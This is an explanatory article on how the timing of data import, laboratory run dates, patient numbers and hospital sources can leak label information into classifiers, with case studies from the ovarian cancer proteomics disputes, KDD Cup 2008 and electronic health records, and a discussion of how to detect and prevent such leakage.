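# Models that learn when their training data was imported, and how to detect this before deployment

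## How the time of import comes to predict the label

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as fraudulent and legitimate payments, by a rule it derives from past examples. Each example pairs a record with a label, the correct class for that record. The label is positive when the record belongs to the class users are looking for, such as fraud or cancer. Few organisations collect all their examples at once. Ordinary payments enter a database as customers make them, while confirmed frauds may arrive from an investigations team in a nightly transfer. A hospital with too few cancer cases this year may add some from an earlier period. When these groups of examples differ in their share of positive labels, a model can predict the label by recognising which group a record came from, without learning to recognise fraud or cancer. It then scores well on test records from the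 same collection and fails on new cases.

Event time is when the thing a record describes happened, such as a customer paying or a radiographer taking an image. Import time is when the record entered the dataset, which can be much later. *Top 10 ways your Machine Learning models may have leakage*, by Ghani, Walsh and Wang, mentions events that reach a database a week, a month or a year late. *The Many Faces of Data Leakage* (2019), a data scientist's working notes, gives the example of health records that staff upload at the end of the week, days after the patient saw the doctor. An import batch is a group of records collected, processed or loaded together. A timing trace is anything in a record that reveals its batch or date.

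A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the dataset but not in the model's actual use. Leakage, the broader and older term, is information about the label that reaches the model in the dataset but will not legitimately be available in use. This definition combines two sources. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, define leakage as predictive information about the target that enters through the collection, aggregation and preparation of the data, and Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, in *Leakage in data mining*, emphasize that the model should not legitimately have had that information. Rosset and colleagues, who won two medical data-mining competitions in 2008 in part by finding leakage, list pooling data from several sources or points in time, without hiding where each record came from, as one of its two most common causes. Confounding here is the association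 between batch and label that the pooling creates.

Researchers often measure a classifier by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Accuracy is misleading when positives are rare. If 4% of payments are fraudulent, a program that calls every payment legitimate is right 96% of the time but finds no fraud. Its AUC is 0.5 because it gives every payment the same score, which makes every pair a tie.

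### An invented example

Suppose a payments company trains a fraud model on 100,000 records. Its system recorded 96,000 legitimate transactions live, 4,000 in each hour of the day, and 960 frauds live, 40 in each hour. Another 3,040 frauds were discovered later. A nightly job loaded these between 02:00 and 03:00 and stamped them with the time of loading. The frauds themselves had happened evenly around the clock.

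| Time stamped on the record | Legitimate | Fraud | Share that is fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 to 03:00 | 4,000 | 3,080 | 43.5% |
| Each other hour | 4,000 | 40 | 0.99% |
| All 24 hours | 96,000 | 4,000 | 4.0% |

Now take the crudest possible model, which flags a payment if its stamp falls between 02:00 and 03:00 and otherwise does nothing. It catches 3,080 of 4,000 frauds, or 77%, and flags 4,000 of 96,000 legitimate payments, or 4.2%. Its AUC follows from the definition. Draw one fraud and one legitimate payment at random. The fraud gets the higher score if it lies inside the hour and the legitimate payment outside, which has probability 0.77 × 0.958 = 0.738. The two tie if both lie inside the hour (0.77 × 0.042 = 0.032) or both outside (0.23 × 0.958 = 0.220), and half of that is 0.126. The sum is 0.864. For any yes/no rule the arithmetic reduces to

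AUC = (1 + share of positives flagged − share of negatives flagged) / 2.

In live use, the system stamps every payment as it happens, so one in 24 frauds and one in 24 legitimate payments fall between 02:00 and 03:00. The rule flags 4.2% of both, and its AUC is 0.5. It would catch about 167 of 4,000 frauds. A model that had learned the rates in the table and output probabilities would put the risk of fraud at 43.5% for payments in that hour and 0.99% for all others, when the true rate is 4% throughout.

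Ordinary training rewards a model for using the time of import to predict the label. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, trace the problem to the training objective, which averages the error over all records regardless of which attribute produced the prediction. If an attribute is strongly correlated with the label and is easier to learn than the features that matter, the model will prioritise it. Many classifiers minimise log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. In the payments data, a model that predicts 4% for every payment has a log loss of 0.168. Using only whether the stamp falls in the loading hour reduces this by 40%, to 0.100.

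Leakage also harms the model itself, beyond inflating its evaluation score. *Be Careful from Data Leakage* (Mendelson, 2022) points out that a leaking feature gets too much weight and keeps the model from learning how the other features interact. Removing the timestamp after training would therefore not give the company the model it could have had by training without it.

### Why a random split reports 0.864

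Developers test the model on records held back from training, and the most common way to choose these records is a random split. With a fifth of the payments held back, the test set has about 19,200 legitimate payments and 800 frauds. About 800 of the legitimate payments and 616 of the frauds are stamped between 02:00 and 03:00. So the rule again catches 77% of frauds and flags 4.2% of legitimate payments, and the test again gives 0.864, typically to within 0.01.

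A random split keeps the proportions of every batch the same in the training and test sets, so the association between batch and label carries over fully into the test set. Repeating the split does not help, and neither does cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set. A larger dataset only makes the estimate vary less around 0.864. That figure correctly estimates how well the rule would do on more records that the company assembled in the same way, but the company wants to know how well it would do on records that nobody has assembled yet. A split by date would not expose this particular job either, because the job runs every night and its records land on both sides. Tests on later data do help where the import practice has changed in between.

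*SpurBreast* (2025) deliberately creates the same situation with breast MRI scans. In its training and validation data, all positive images have one property and all negative images have another, but this link is absent from the test data. A model that exploits the property can do well in training and validation, but is expected to score significantly lower on the test.

How much a shared batch inflates a realistic model's score depends on how much genuine signal the model also has. In the simulations of *bioLeak* (2026), an R package of leakage checks, models without leakage had a mean AUC of 0.75, and a batch associated with the label added 0.093 on average. The gain shrank as the number of records grew and the real signal came to dominate. These figures come from one simulation design, and the accompanying text warns against reading them as a general ranking of kinds of leakage.

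Benchmarks that compare a careless procedure with a careful one can miss the effect. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) ran 600 such comparisons and found, for example, that computing category averages from all the labels before the split raised AUC by an average of 2.42 percentage points. Each comparison scored both procedures on the same random split, so a batch association in the data would raise both scores alike, and the difference between them could stay near zero. Sharma excludes temporal leakage from the benchmark's scope.

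### From label to batch to trace

In the payments data, the label determines how a record is imported. When investigators confirm a fraud, the record goes into the nightly job, which leaves a trace on it, in this case a timestamp. In live use, nobody knows the label when a payment arrives, so the label cannot affect how the record is imported.

By Bayes' rule, the odds of fraud given a trace equal the prior odds of fraud multiplied by the ratio of the probability that a fraud carries the trace to the probability that a legitimate payment does.

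Odds given the trace = odds beforehand × P(trace | fraud) / P(trace | legitimate)

In the dataset, the odds before seeing the stamp are 4,000 to 96,000, or 1/24 (about 0.0417). A stamp in the loading hour raises them to 0.77, which is the 43.5% probability in the table. The ratio of the new odds to the old is about 18.5. In live use that ratio is 1, so the stamp doesn't change the odds.

A second structure produces the same kind of table. Suppose a screening service sees few cancers and a treatment centre sees many, and each numbers its patients in its own range. The source then influences both the share of positive labels and the trace, while the label has no influence on which source a patient comes from. This is confounding. Rosset and colleagues at first suspected something like it behind the patient numbers in the KDD Cup 2008 data, but the organisers later explained that they had added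 cases from other periods to get more positives. The counts alone cannot show which structure produced them, so someone has to find out how the records entered the dataset.

### What can carry the trace

The most obvious trace is an explicit time column, such as "created at" or an hour or weekday that a developer has computed from it. It is easy to spot in the list of features and quick to delete.

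Other fields can reveal the time of import without stating it. If a database numbers its records in sequence, each number reflects the record's order of arrival. Privacy measures can make this worse because they may replace a true identifier with a number from an IT system that reflects when and where it was issued, as Rosset and colleagues note. *Label leakage through file headers* (Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi, 2026) reports that, in one part of a public mammography collection, a model given only the serial number from the patient's identifier distinguished malignant from benign cases with an AUC of 0.9926. The serial number contains no date, but a score that high is possible only if long runs of the sequence belong mostly to one class.

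A missing field can also reveal when a record was imported. If the nightly job copies the amount and the merchant but has no access to the customer's device type, an empty device field identifies the batch as surely as a timestamp would. In the INFORMS 2008 contest, one of the two that Rosset and colleagues won, missing values revealed the label, though they came from an editing step and not from a late import. The task was to find cases of pneumonia in hospital files from which the organisers had deleted the pneumonia codes. This left some records with a marker for a medical condition but no condition code, and every such record in the test data was positive. The team estimated that this leak alone gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.88 for the winning entry and 0.83 for the runner-up. Software that built features automatically also reached 0.88 without anyone pointing it to the missing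 codes, so a developer could have relied on the leak without knowing it.

The content can also carry traces of when it was imported. Images from one period may be sharper, for example, because the clinic used another scanner or export setting. Toufah and colleagues resized every image in a different mammography collection to the same dimensions and gave a simple model four summary statistics of texture and contrast. It still separated suspicious from normal cases with an AUC of 0.847. In such a case there is no column to delete, and the image property that identifies the batch may overlap with the one that indicates disease. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) retells the best-known example, a legend of doubtful truth in which a military tank detector learned the colour of the sky because the photographs with and without tanks were taken on days with different weather.

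These traces often occur together. Removing the time column from the payments data would lower the one-line rule's score to 0.5, but it might barely change the score of a larger model that can identify the batch from the record number or the empty device field.

### Which timing associations are spurious

Two similar problems call for different remedies. In the first, a feature contains data from the future. Rosset and colleagues describe an IBM model meant to predict which companies would buy IBM's products. The team added text from the companies' websites, but could get only the current versions, which often named products the companies had already bought. Rosset and colleagues propose using only values that people could have observed at the time of prediction, without any later updates.

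That rule would help in the payments example, because the loading stamp is itself a later update and the company could replace it with the time of the payment. It does not help when whole records come from different periods. Mendelson describes a hypothetical case in which trying to avoid future data creates the batch problem. A developer wants to predict purchases and cuts off each buyer's history at the date of purchase. Non-buyers have no such date, so the developer cuts off their histories today. No record contains data from after its cutoff, but the buyers' records end at dates spread over several years and the non-buyers' all end today, so the model learns to tell old data from recent data.

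DataEval's *Data Leakage*, the documentation of a data-checking library, distinguishes three problems: failures to separate training data from test data, features that are not legitimately available at prediction time, and test sets that do not represent the population in question. Using future data is an example of the second. The import problem is often an example of the third, because every live payment has a recording time, so the feature is available but is no longer associated with fraud.

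The other related problem is real change over time, which practitioners call drift. *Something Went Bump in the Data* (Fantes, 2026) describes it from the perspective of a company that builds fraud models, with examples such as a partner adding a checkbox to a form or a new data source making the inputs richer. A model that suffers from drift worked at first, then got worse as the world changed. A model that relies on an import batch has no such good period, because the association is absent from the first live payment onward. Real patterns in time can also be useful. If thieves did prefer the small hours, a model would predict fraud better by using the hour of the payment.

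A predictor is sound, rather than a shortcut, if its association with the label will still hold when the model is used. The association need not be causal. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, and *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) shows why that definition is too strict for prediction. The brightness of the night and the range of the tide both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but a model could predict tides fairly well from the light because the moon will go on linking them. From a close reading of 65 works, Bell and Wang identify four grounds on which machine-learning researchers object to a correlation: it is irrelevant to the task, it does not generalise to unseen data, a human would not use it, or it does harm. The criterion here is generalisation, but a timing association that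 meets it can still be objectionable on one of the other grounds.

Whether a model can legitimately use such information depends on the model's intended use. Rosset and colleagues consider a patient number that marks a subset of the population. If patients were put into the subset because they had cancer, the model should not use the number. If the subset is, for example, a region where cancer is more common, and the model will serve the same regions, the information is legitimate, though they would prefer that the model use the region itself instead of a range of numbers. No statistic computed from the dataset can settle which case applies, because the criterion concerns records that do not exist yet. Settling it requires knowing how the old records arrived and how the new ones will.

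### How well documented the literal case is

A search of the web and research preprints found no first-hand account of a model that relied on a scheduled import job. This is weak evidence about how often it happens, because the search did not cover competition write-ups or forum archives, which might well contain such accounts, and companies have little reason to publish mistakes of this kind.

Practitioners describe related problems, but not a real case in which the time of import came to predict the label. Mendelson's buyers and non-buyers are hypothetical. Ghani and colleagues say that late-arriving data is fairly common in their projects, but they are concerned that the model will lack it in use. *The Model That Learned From the Future* (2025) describes a healthcare claims processor's fraud model that went from 99.7% in validation to a precision of 61% in production (precision is the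 share of flagged cases that really are fraud). This personal account is unverified, and it attributes the drop to a feature computed from data after the prediction date. *Three Subtle Examples of Data Leakage*, another practitioner's account, which its author describes as lightly fictionalised, suggests that a random split is not always harmful. It did no harm on one set of auction data, but it did on another because sellers had offered near-identical lots in quick succession and the split put some on each side.

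The published evidence concerns cases similar to the nightly job, in which labels are related to the dates when laboratories ran their samples, the periods when people collected different classes, or the order of identifiers. For instance, *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) reports that the first three digits of a tweet's identifier, which reflect when it was posted, predict the label far better than chance in some datasets. As in the payments example, the batches in these cases differ in their share of positives, and a trace in the data distinguishes them. A scheduled import of confirmed cases creates both conditions, so it is reasonable to infer that import time can also predict the label, though how often this happens is unknown.

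## Laboratory run dates and patient numbers, 2002 to 2014

In 2002 Petricoin and colleagues, working in a joint programme of the US National Cancer Institute and the Food and Drug Administration, reported in *The Lancet* that a blood test could detect ovarian cancer almost without error. Their test used mass spectrometry, which sorts the molecules in a sample by mass-to-charge ratio (m/z) and records an intensity at each value. A classifier then used the pattern of intensities to separate women with cancer from healthy controls. The programme put its raw data online and later added two more datasets. It made the rerun dataset by processing the same blood samples on a different type of chip, and the new-sample dataset by processing new blood samples on that chip.

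Two outside groups, Sorace and Zhan in 2003 and Baggerly, Morris and Coombes in 2004, analysed these data and concluded that much of the pattern could come from how the laboratory had processed the samples. Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007) recount both analyses and the original team's reply in *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data*, but they give one side's account because they were a party to the dispute.

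Both groups found that the intensities at just two m/z values, 2.79 and 245.2, perfectly separated cancers from controls in the new-sample dataset. The scans went up to 20,000, and the calibration did not extend as low as either value. Baggerly and colleagues expected only noise at 2.79, which is too small even for a single amino acid. They use such regions as a negative test. If the classes differ where there should be no biological signal, the laboratory may have handled their samples differently, and a difference in handling should affect the rest of the spectrum too.

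Another group chose 18 m/z values on the rerun dataset that also separated cancers from controls perfectly in the new-sample dataset, which seemed to confirm the blood test. Baggerly and colleagues found that 18 values picked at random did almost as well. At 13 of the 18 chosen values, the class with the higher intensity in one dataset had the lower intensity in the other, which should not happen with a genuine marker of cancer. They also argued that the programme had posted both datasets with the instrument's default calibration, which put the m/z values off by about 3.9% in one and 2.5% in the other. The instrument is nominally accurate to a few tenths of a percent. The same m/z value therefore did not correspond to the same molecule in both datasets, so a real biological difference at a given value in one should not have appeared at that value in the other.

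The original team replied that it had mixed cancers and controls at random on every chip, which would rule out a bias from processing order. It warned against drawing strong conclusions from values outside the calibrated range, suggested that poorly understood small molecules might explain the separation, and objected to extending the suspicion to its other data. But by December 2004 the programme had stated on its website that it had not randomised the samples in the new-sample dataset. Baggerly and colleagues had also found a subset of the 2002 samples that the laboratory had clearly not randomised, and they note that the reply did not address this.

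The programme later produced higher-resolution spectra, for which the laboratory ran all the controls before all the cancers. A machine breakdown then mostly affected the later spectra. One peak separated the second half of the cancer patients from everyone else, which matches when the samples were run. The original team answered that it had planned this order and had never claimed to randomise these samples. This confirms the main problem, which is that when every cancer is run after every control, a classifier that detects a change in the machine can get the same score as one that detects cancer. Baggerly and colleagues accept that the differences could still be biological, but these data cannot show whether they are.

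### Run dates in a chemotherapy predictor

A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample, and its output file records when the laboratory scanned it. In 2007 Dressman and colleagues published a model, built from such files, that predicted whether ovarian tumours would respond to platinum-based chemotherapy. They had trained it on 83 samples and tested it on 36, according to *Comparing Responders with Nonresponders* (Baggerly, Neeley and Coombes, 2007). The same three critics extracted the dates from the files, and their *Extracting Chip Run Dates* (2007) lists 16 dates between September 2002 and June 2004, with a gap of more than eight months in the middle. On some dates the outcomes were very uneven.

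| Run date | Responded | Did not respond |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September 2002 | 10 | 0 |
| 23 October 2002 | 2 | 7 |
| 21 December 2002 | 0 | 3 |
| All 16 dates | 85 | 34 |

If response had nothing to do with run date, about 71% of patients on each date should have responded. Baggerly and colleagues calculated a probability of 0.035 that all ten patients on a date would respond and 0.023 that none of three would, and thought this unremarkable across so many dates. They gave no figure for 23 October, where the same calculation gives 0.003. A chi-squared test on the counts for all 16 dates gives a statistic of 41 with 15 degrees of freedom. Chance would produce a value that large less than once in a thousand times, though the small counts make this approximate. Survival also varied with run date. Every patient whose sample the laboratory ran on the first date had a recorded survival of more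 than seven years.

The critics made their case in a letter, *Run batch effects potentially compromise the usefulness of genomic signatures* (2008). Dressman's team replied that there was no such confounding and that their method corrected for batch differences anyway. They added that the critics' own notes on run dates had listed response among the variables that did not appear to be confounded. Coombes (2008), in *Modifications to "Run Batch Effects and Ovarian Cancer"*, admitted that this summary was mistaken and apologised for it. He maintained that survival was strongly confounded with run date and that response was confounded with at least some batches, and the counts support him on response. He also objected that Dressman's team had described their correction too vaguely for anyone to reproduce.

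Krzystanek, Szallasi and Eklund (2013) confirmed in *Biasogram* that response varied with run date, most clearly on the first two dates, and reported that the paper on the predictor had been retracted in 2012. The retraction does not prove that the predictor had learned the run date, since the critics had also found other serious flaws. Krzystanek and colleagues tried to find out whether the confounding had influenced the choice of genes, but the published genes had no visible association with response, probably because of human error. There is better evidence that confounding affected a related result. A commentary distributed by Bioconductor, a software project for genomic data, notes that the association between activation of certain gene pathways and survival was no longer significant in analyses that adjusted for batch.

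### The patient numbers in KDD Cup 2008

In both ovarian disputes, the batch was a laboratory run. The KDD Cup 2008, a data-mining competition that Siemens organised, is closer to the import problem because the organisers deliberately added positive cases from another period. They supplied mammography data from 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. Siemens software had marked 102,294 suspicious locations, or candidates, in the images and described each with 117 unexplained numerical features. Of these candidates, 623 were malignant.

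In *Breast Cancer Identification*, Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008) describe how their team won. They plotted the labels against the patient number and found that the numbers fell into three separate ranges.

| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| Above 4,000,000 | 1,044 | 1.7% |

All 18 cancer patients in the highest range had numbers between 4,000,000 and 4,870,000, along with only three healthy patients. The other 1,023 patients in the range had higher numbers, and all were healthy. Ranking patients only by the cancer rate in their number group gives an AUC of about 0.94, estimated from these rounded figures. The winners chose the 4,870,000 boundary after seeing the labels, which would normally make the AUC too optimistic, but they report that the pattern also held in the competition's test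 data.

One task was to rank the candidates by how likely they were to be malignant. The organisers plotted the share of cancer patients an entry found against its false alarms per image. The score was the area under this curve between 0.2 and 0.3 false alarms, so the maximum was 0.1. In the winners' internal test, a linear model scored 0.0834 using the 117 features and 0.0882 with the number group added. This means that, on average over that range, it found about 83% of the cancer patients without the number group and 88% with it. The winning entry scored 0.0933 after further refinements, and the runner-up scored 0.089.

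The patient number mattered far more in the other task, which was to submit the longest possible list of patients who were certainly healthy. A single cancer patient on the list disqualified the entry. On the training set, models without the number usually listed their first cancer patient within about 200 patients, and models with it only at around 1,100. The team submitted 1,020 patients, of whom about 970 came from the group with the highest numbers. The task was meant to simulate a tool that spares radiologists from examining healthy women, and the winning model, used this way, would have cleared most of these women because of an administrative number.

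Perlich and colleagues give the organisers' explanation of the added cases in one sentence, without stating the periods or matching them to the number ranges. It is still a documented case of someone adding positives from another time and leaving a trace in the data, much like the nightly job in the payments example.

### Predicting the source from the healthy cases

The winners doubted that deleting the patient number, the obvious remedy, would be enough, because images from different sources could also differ in other ways, such as machine calibration or average brightness.

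They tested this by training a logistic model, a standard linear classifier, to predict the number group from the 117 features. They used only negative candidates because cancer was much more common in some groups than in others. A model trained on both classes could have predicted the group by recognising cancer, even if the sources did not otherwise differ. If the features contained no information about the source, the AUC would be near 0.5. It was 0.865 for the group with numbers below 20,000 and 0.75 for the group above 4,870,000.

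The source-prediction test checks whether features and batch are independent among records with the same label. If they are not, and the batches differ in their share of positives, a model can improve its score by inferring the batch. In the KDD data, the odds of cancer were 118 to 1,594, or 0.074, over all patients and about 0.56 in the lowest range of patient numbers. Knowing that a patient was in that range would multiply the odds by about 7.6, without any evidence of a tumour. The features gave only partial knowledge of the range, but a model could still raise a patient's cancer score to the extent that they indicated the lowest range.

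Perlich and colleagues concluded that all participants had probably benefited without knowing it and that all the reported results were likely inflated. The test supports the claim that models could have benefited in this way, but it does not measure how much any cancer model did. Adding the patient number still improved the winners' score, so the features cannot have contained all the information in the number. A high AUC in this test can also reflect real differences between the patients, such as age, that would matter in actual use.

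The dataset had about 60 candidates per patient, so all candidates from one patient must also go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the model may recognise the patient and appear to have recognised the source. The winners split by patient when they compared their cancer models, but they do not state how they split for this test.

### From a competition trick to a definition of leakage

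Rosset and Perlich, both members of the winning team, worked with Kaufman on a general account of the problem in 2011, and the three extended it with Stitelman in 2012. They define leakage by whether the model may legitimately have the information. They considered earlier treatments too narrow, particularly for data that violate the usual assumption of independent records from a single distribution, as pooled batches often do.

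To prevent leakage, "Leakage in Data Mining" proposes managing data in a specific way and then applying a "learn-predict separation". Broadly, this means keeping information that is available only for learning, such as the label and anything derived from it, apart from the information the model will have when it makes a prediction. Rosset and colleagues had already given a version of this rule for predictions about the future, under which a model may use only values observable at the time of prediction.

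Rosset and colleagues say that this guarantees there is no leakage if developers implement it successfully. With import batches, developers must also apply it to the selection of records, by asking whether anyone used the label to decide which cases to collect or when. Even if every mammogram in a dataset predates its diagnosis, the organisers might have chosen which period to draw on because they knew it contained cancers.

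Kaufman and colleagues also offer ways for developers who had no control over data collection to detect leakage. Rosset and colleagues had earlier described three approaches. Exploratory analysis, in which someone examines the data with few preconceptions, revealed the patient numbers.

Another approach is to investigate results that are much better or worse than expected, or that change sharply after a small change to the model. In the INFORMS pneumonia contest, a model's AUC rose from 0.80 to 0.88 when the team let it treat each number of recorded conditions as a separate category instead of treating the number as a quantity. The model could then give a special weight to a count of zero, which was a trace of the deleted pneumonia codes. This approach is less useful when the inflated result looks plausible. A KDD model without the patient number found about 83% of cancer patients, which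 would probably not have raised suspicion.

The remaining approach is to learn early how the model will be used, by talking to future users, examining the data feeds it will receive and running a trial. A live trial addresses the question most directly, but the developers must first build the model and then wait for outcomes.

### What cross-validation reports when batch and label overlap

Olivetti, Greiner and Avesani (2012), in *ADHD diagnosis from multiple data sources with batch effects*, show how much a score can depend on how the researchers split the data. They used brain scans and personal data from 923 young people at eight research centres, 38% of whom had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Some participants had several scans, which made 1,339 recordings in total. The batches are centres and repeat scans of the same person, not import dates, but the statistical problem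 is similar. The centres also differed in their share of patients. At one, 89 of 97 participants were controls, and at another 132 of 253 were.

The team evaluated the same method in three ways. Ordinary cross-validation could put one person's scans in both the training and test sets. A stricter version kept all of a person's scans in the same set, and the strictest kept all scans from a site in the same set. The table gives results for the four most informative data sources combined, with shares calculated from the published counts.

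| What the split kept together | Accuracy | ADHD cases flagged | Controls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 68% | 12% |
| Each person | 67% | 49% | 22% |
| Each site | 50% | 26% | 34% |

Labelling everyone a control would have been about 61% accurate, so the middle result is less impressive than it looks and the last is worse than this baseline. At sites it had not trained on, the model flagged a larger share of controls than of patients. Olivetti and colleagues therefore also used a Bayes factor, which weighs the evidence that the predictions depend on the diagnosis against the evidence that they do not. Its logarithm fell from 148 to 25 and then to 0.04, where zero means the evidence favours neither.

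The fall from 80% to 67% mainly concerns repeat scans of people the model had already seen. The further fall to 50% concerns sites, but a shortcut may not explain all of it. Even a sound model can do worse at a new site because the scanner or instructions differ, and one of the four data sources was a code for site and person, which is useless at a new site. Olivetti and colleagues caution that another method might give different results and that their results do not prove that the scans contain no information about ADHD.

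In real data, nobody knows how well the model should have done. Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014), in *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*, avoided this problem by simulating the batches and the differences between classes. They randomly drew samples from real gene measurements in a clinical trial and split them into two equal groups, as if these were patients and controls. They then divided the samples into two simulated batches and changed the measured activity of many genes in one batch. In some simulations each batch contained the same mix of the two groups, and in others the mix differed moderately, strongly or completely. They trained four kinds of classifier, estimated the error of each by cross-validation and compared it with the error on new data without the batch effect.

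In one set of simulations, no gene truly differed between the groups, so no classifier could do better than guessing, and the error on new data stayed close to 50%. When the groups were spread evenly over the batches, cross-validation also gave an error of about 50%, though less consistently. As the overlap between batch and group increased, the classifiers relied on more of the genes that differed only between batches, and the cross-validation error fell. It reached zero when batch and group coincided completely, although the classifiers still had no predictive ability.

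In other simulations, some genes truly differed between the groups. Cross-validation was then accurate as long as the overlap was low or moderate, because the classifiers had a real signal to use. With more overlap, the estimates again became too optimistic. How strongly batch effects influenced a classifier depended partly on how it chose its genes. A method that tested each gene separately picked more batch-related genes than one that considered all genes together.

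A batch effect therefore distorts the score only if it is associated with the label. Krzystanek and colleagues found a similar contrast in two real breast cancer studies, using a measure of technical quality instead of a batch. In one study, this measure was correlated with response to the drug docetaxel, and only one of 92 candidate genes held up in 72 other patients. In the other, the measure also affected many genes but was almost uncorrelated with response, and a 30-gene predictor held up in independent patients.

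### Why correction fails where randomisation works

When researchers know about a batch, they often try to remove its effect statistically. A simple model of one measurement shows the limit of this approach:

x = a + βy + γb + e

Here y is 1 for a cancer patient and 0 for a control, b is 1 for one batch and 0 for the other, β is the effect of the disease, γ is the effect of the batch, a is a baseline and e is random noise. If every cancer patient is in one batch and every control in the other, then b = y and the equation becomes

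x = a + (β + γ)y + e.

The data now determine only the sum of the two effects. A disease effect of 2 with no batch effect fits exactly as well as a batch effect of 2 with no disease effect. More records from the same two batches would improve the estimate of the sum but would not show how to divide it between the two effects.

If the overlap is incomplete, the two effects can be separated in principle, but the estimates are less reliable. The variance of the estimated disease effect is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be with no overlap, where r is the correlation between y and b. With equal numbers of patients and controls, if 90% of the patients and 10% of the controls are in one batch, r is 0.8 and the variance is 2.8 times as large. At 99% and 1%, it is about 25 times as large. An error in the estimated batch effect leaves a false difference between the classes after correction. If the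 researchers corrected the whole dataset before splitting it, that difference is in both the training and test sets, and it counts as signal in cross-validation.

Soneson and colleagues tried ComBat, a widely used method that estimates a shift and a scale for every gene in every batch and uses them to adjust the measurements. It produced better classifiers when there was a real signal and little overlap between batches and groups, but when the overlap was strong, cross-validation still overestimated performance. Soneson and colleagues think this is probably because they had set ComBat to preserve differences associated with the groups, so it also preserved the part of the batch effect that coincided with the groups.

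With complete overlap they could not give ComBat that instruction, and the error went the other way, with cross-validation results often far worse than guessing. Suppose one batch contains ten patients and the correction makes their average for some gene exactly zero. If the eight patients in the training set average +0.1, the two in the test set must average −0.4. The classifier learns to associate high values with patients, so it tends to misclassify the test patients, whose values are low. On new data it performs at chance, because test values offset training values only within the corrected dataset.

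Liefaard, Moore and colleagues (2023) later faced the same choice between keeping the batch effect and losing the signal when they tried to detect breast cancer from blood platelets. In *Tumour-educated platelets for breast cancer detection*, they measured gene activity in platelets from 266 women with breast cancer and 212 controls at six hospitals. Two classifiers each reached an AUC of 0.85 on held-out samples from the same collection. On 37 patients and 36 controls from a later study at one of the hospitals, the AUCs were 0.55 and 0.54, with confidence intervals that included 0.5, the value expected by chance.

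Most controls came from one Amsterdam hospital, while the cancer patients came disproportionately from another Amsterdam hospital and one in Boston. On average, the hospital explained 19% of the variation in gene activity and cancer status explained 14%. One correction method left the internal AUC at 0.80, but the samples still clustered by hospital. This method was designed to keep any variation that correlated with cancer status, which in this dataset included much of the hospital effect. ComBat made the clusters less distinct, but the internal AUC fell to 0.59. On the later samples, the two methods had similar AUCs of 0.62 and 0.63.

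Liefaard and colleagues also trained a classifier only on samples from the hospital that later supplied the new ones, which removed any confounding by hospital. It reached an AUC of just 0.62 on the new samples, so the imbalance between hospitals was not the only problem. They infer that each new batch, even from the same hospital, may have its own distribution. The later study also included fewer women with the most advanced cancers, which are easier to detect. That probably explains only a small part of the fall in AUC, since the original classifiers had reached 0.81 on early-stage cancers in the internal test.

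Randomising the processing order prevents the overlap. Suppose a laboratory has blood from 50 patients and 50 controls and can process 20 samples a day for five days. If it processes all the patients first, the day almost determines the diagnosis. If it draws the order at random, each day will have about ten patients, typically give or take two. It can also assign exactly ten patients to each day and randomise the order within the day. Either way, a fault on the fourth day affects both classes about equally, so it adds noise but a classifier gains little by detecting it. The laboratory does not need to know in advance what might go wrong, whereas correcting the data afterwards requires someone to identify the batches or estimate them from the data.

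Randomisation protects only the steps that come after it. In the platelet study, a single centre in Amsterdam did all the sequencing, but each hospital had already isolated the platelets from the blood. One hospital did this within 2 to 6 hours of drawing the blood, and another after 12 to 24 hours. Genes related to platelet activation differed between the hospitals, and randomising the sequencing order could not have removed that difference. Liefaard and colleagues recommend collecting matched patients and controls at the same hospital, standardising the processing time and recording it for every sample.

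## Hospital records, scans and brain recordings that reveal when they were made, 2018 to 2022

In the KDD Cup and the early cancer studies, the batch was recorded as a patient number or a run date. The ordinary content of hospital records, X-rays and brain recordings can also reveal when they were made, and a large enough model can use this information even without being given a date. From 2018 onward, several groups measured how much timing information such data contain and how far models depend on it.

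### What the hour of a laboratory test predicts

A hospital record includes both the result of a laboratory test and the time a doctor ordered it. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared how well each predicts survival. They used the records of 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals in the year from July 2005, and checked whether each patient was still alive three years after that year ended. For each of 272 types of test, they randomly picked one test per patient, almost 8.9 million in all, along with the previous test of the same type if there was one.

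One set of models received the test result and any flag marking it as abnormally high or low. A second set received the hour and weekday of the order, whether the patient had taken the test before and, for pairs of tests, the number of hours between them. All the models also received the patient's age, sex and race.

Whether a test was ordered, regardless of its result, was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 types. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, which included cholesterol tests and other routine check-up tests, they were less likely to die. Agniel and colleagues could build models from pairs of tests for 210 types.

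| What predicted survival best | Types of test |
|---|---|
| Timing and result together | 127 |
| Timing alone | 21 |
| Result alone | 26 |
| Neither improved on age, sex and race | 36 |

Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the 174 types where at least one of them helped.

The white blood cell count shows why. Of patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one. The interval between tests made an even larger difference. Of patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test, 78.9% survived, compared with more than 95% of those with an abnormal count at least a year after theirs. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, and they rarely repeat a test within a day unless something worries them. *Using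 routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (Kervezee, Dashti and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general pattern in which results are more likely to be abnormal at the hours when doctors order fewer tests, but notes that the true relationship is unknown.

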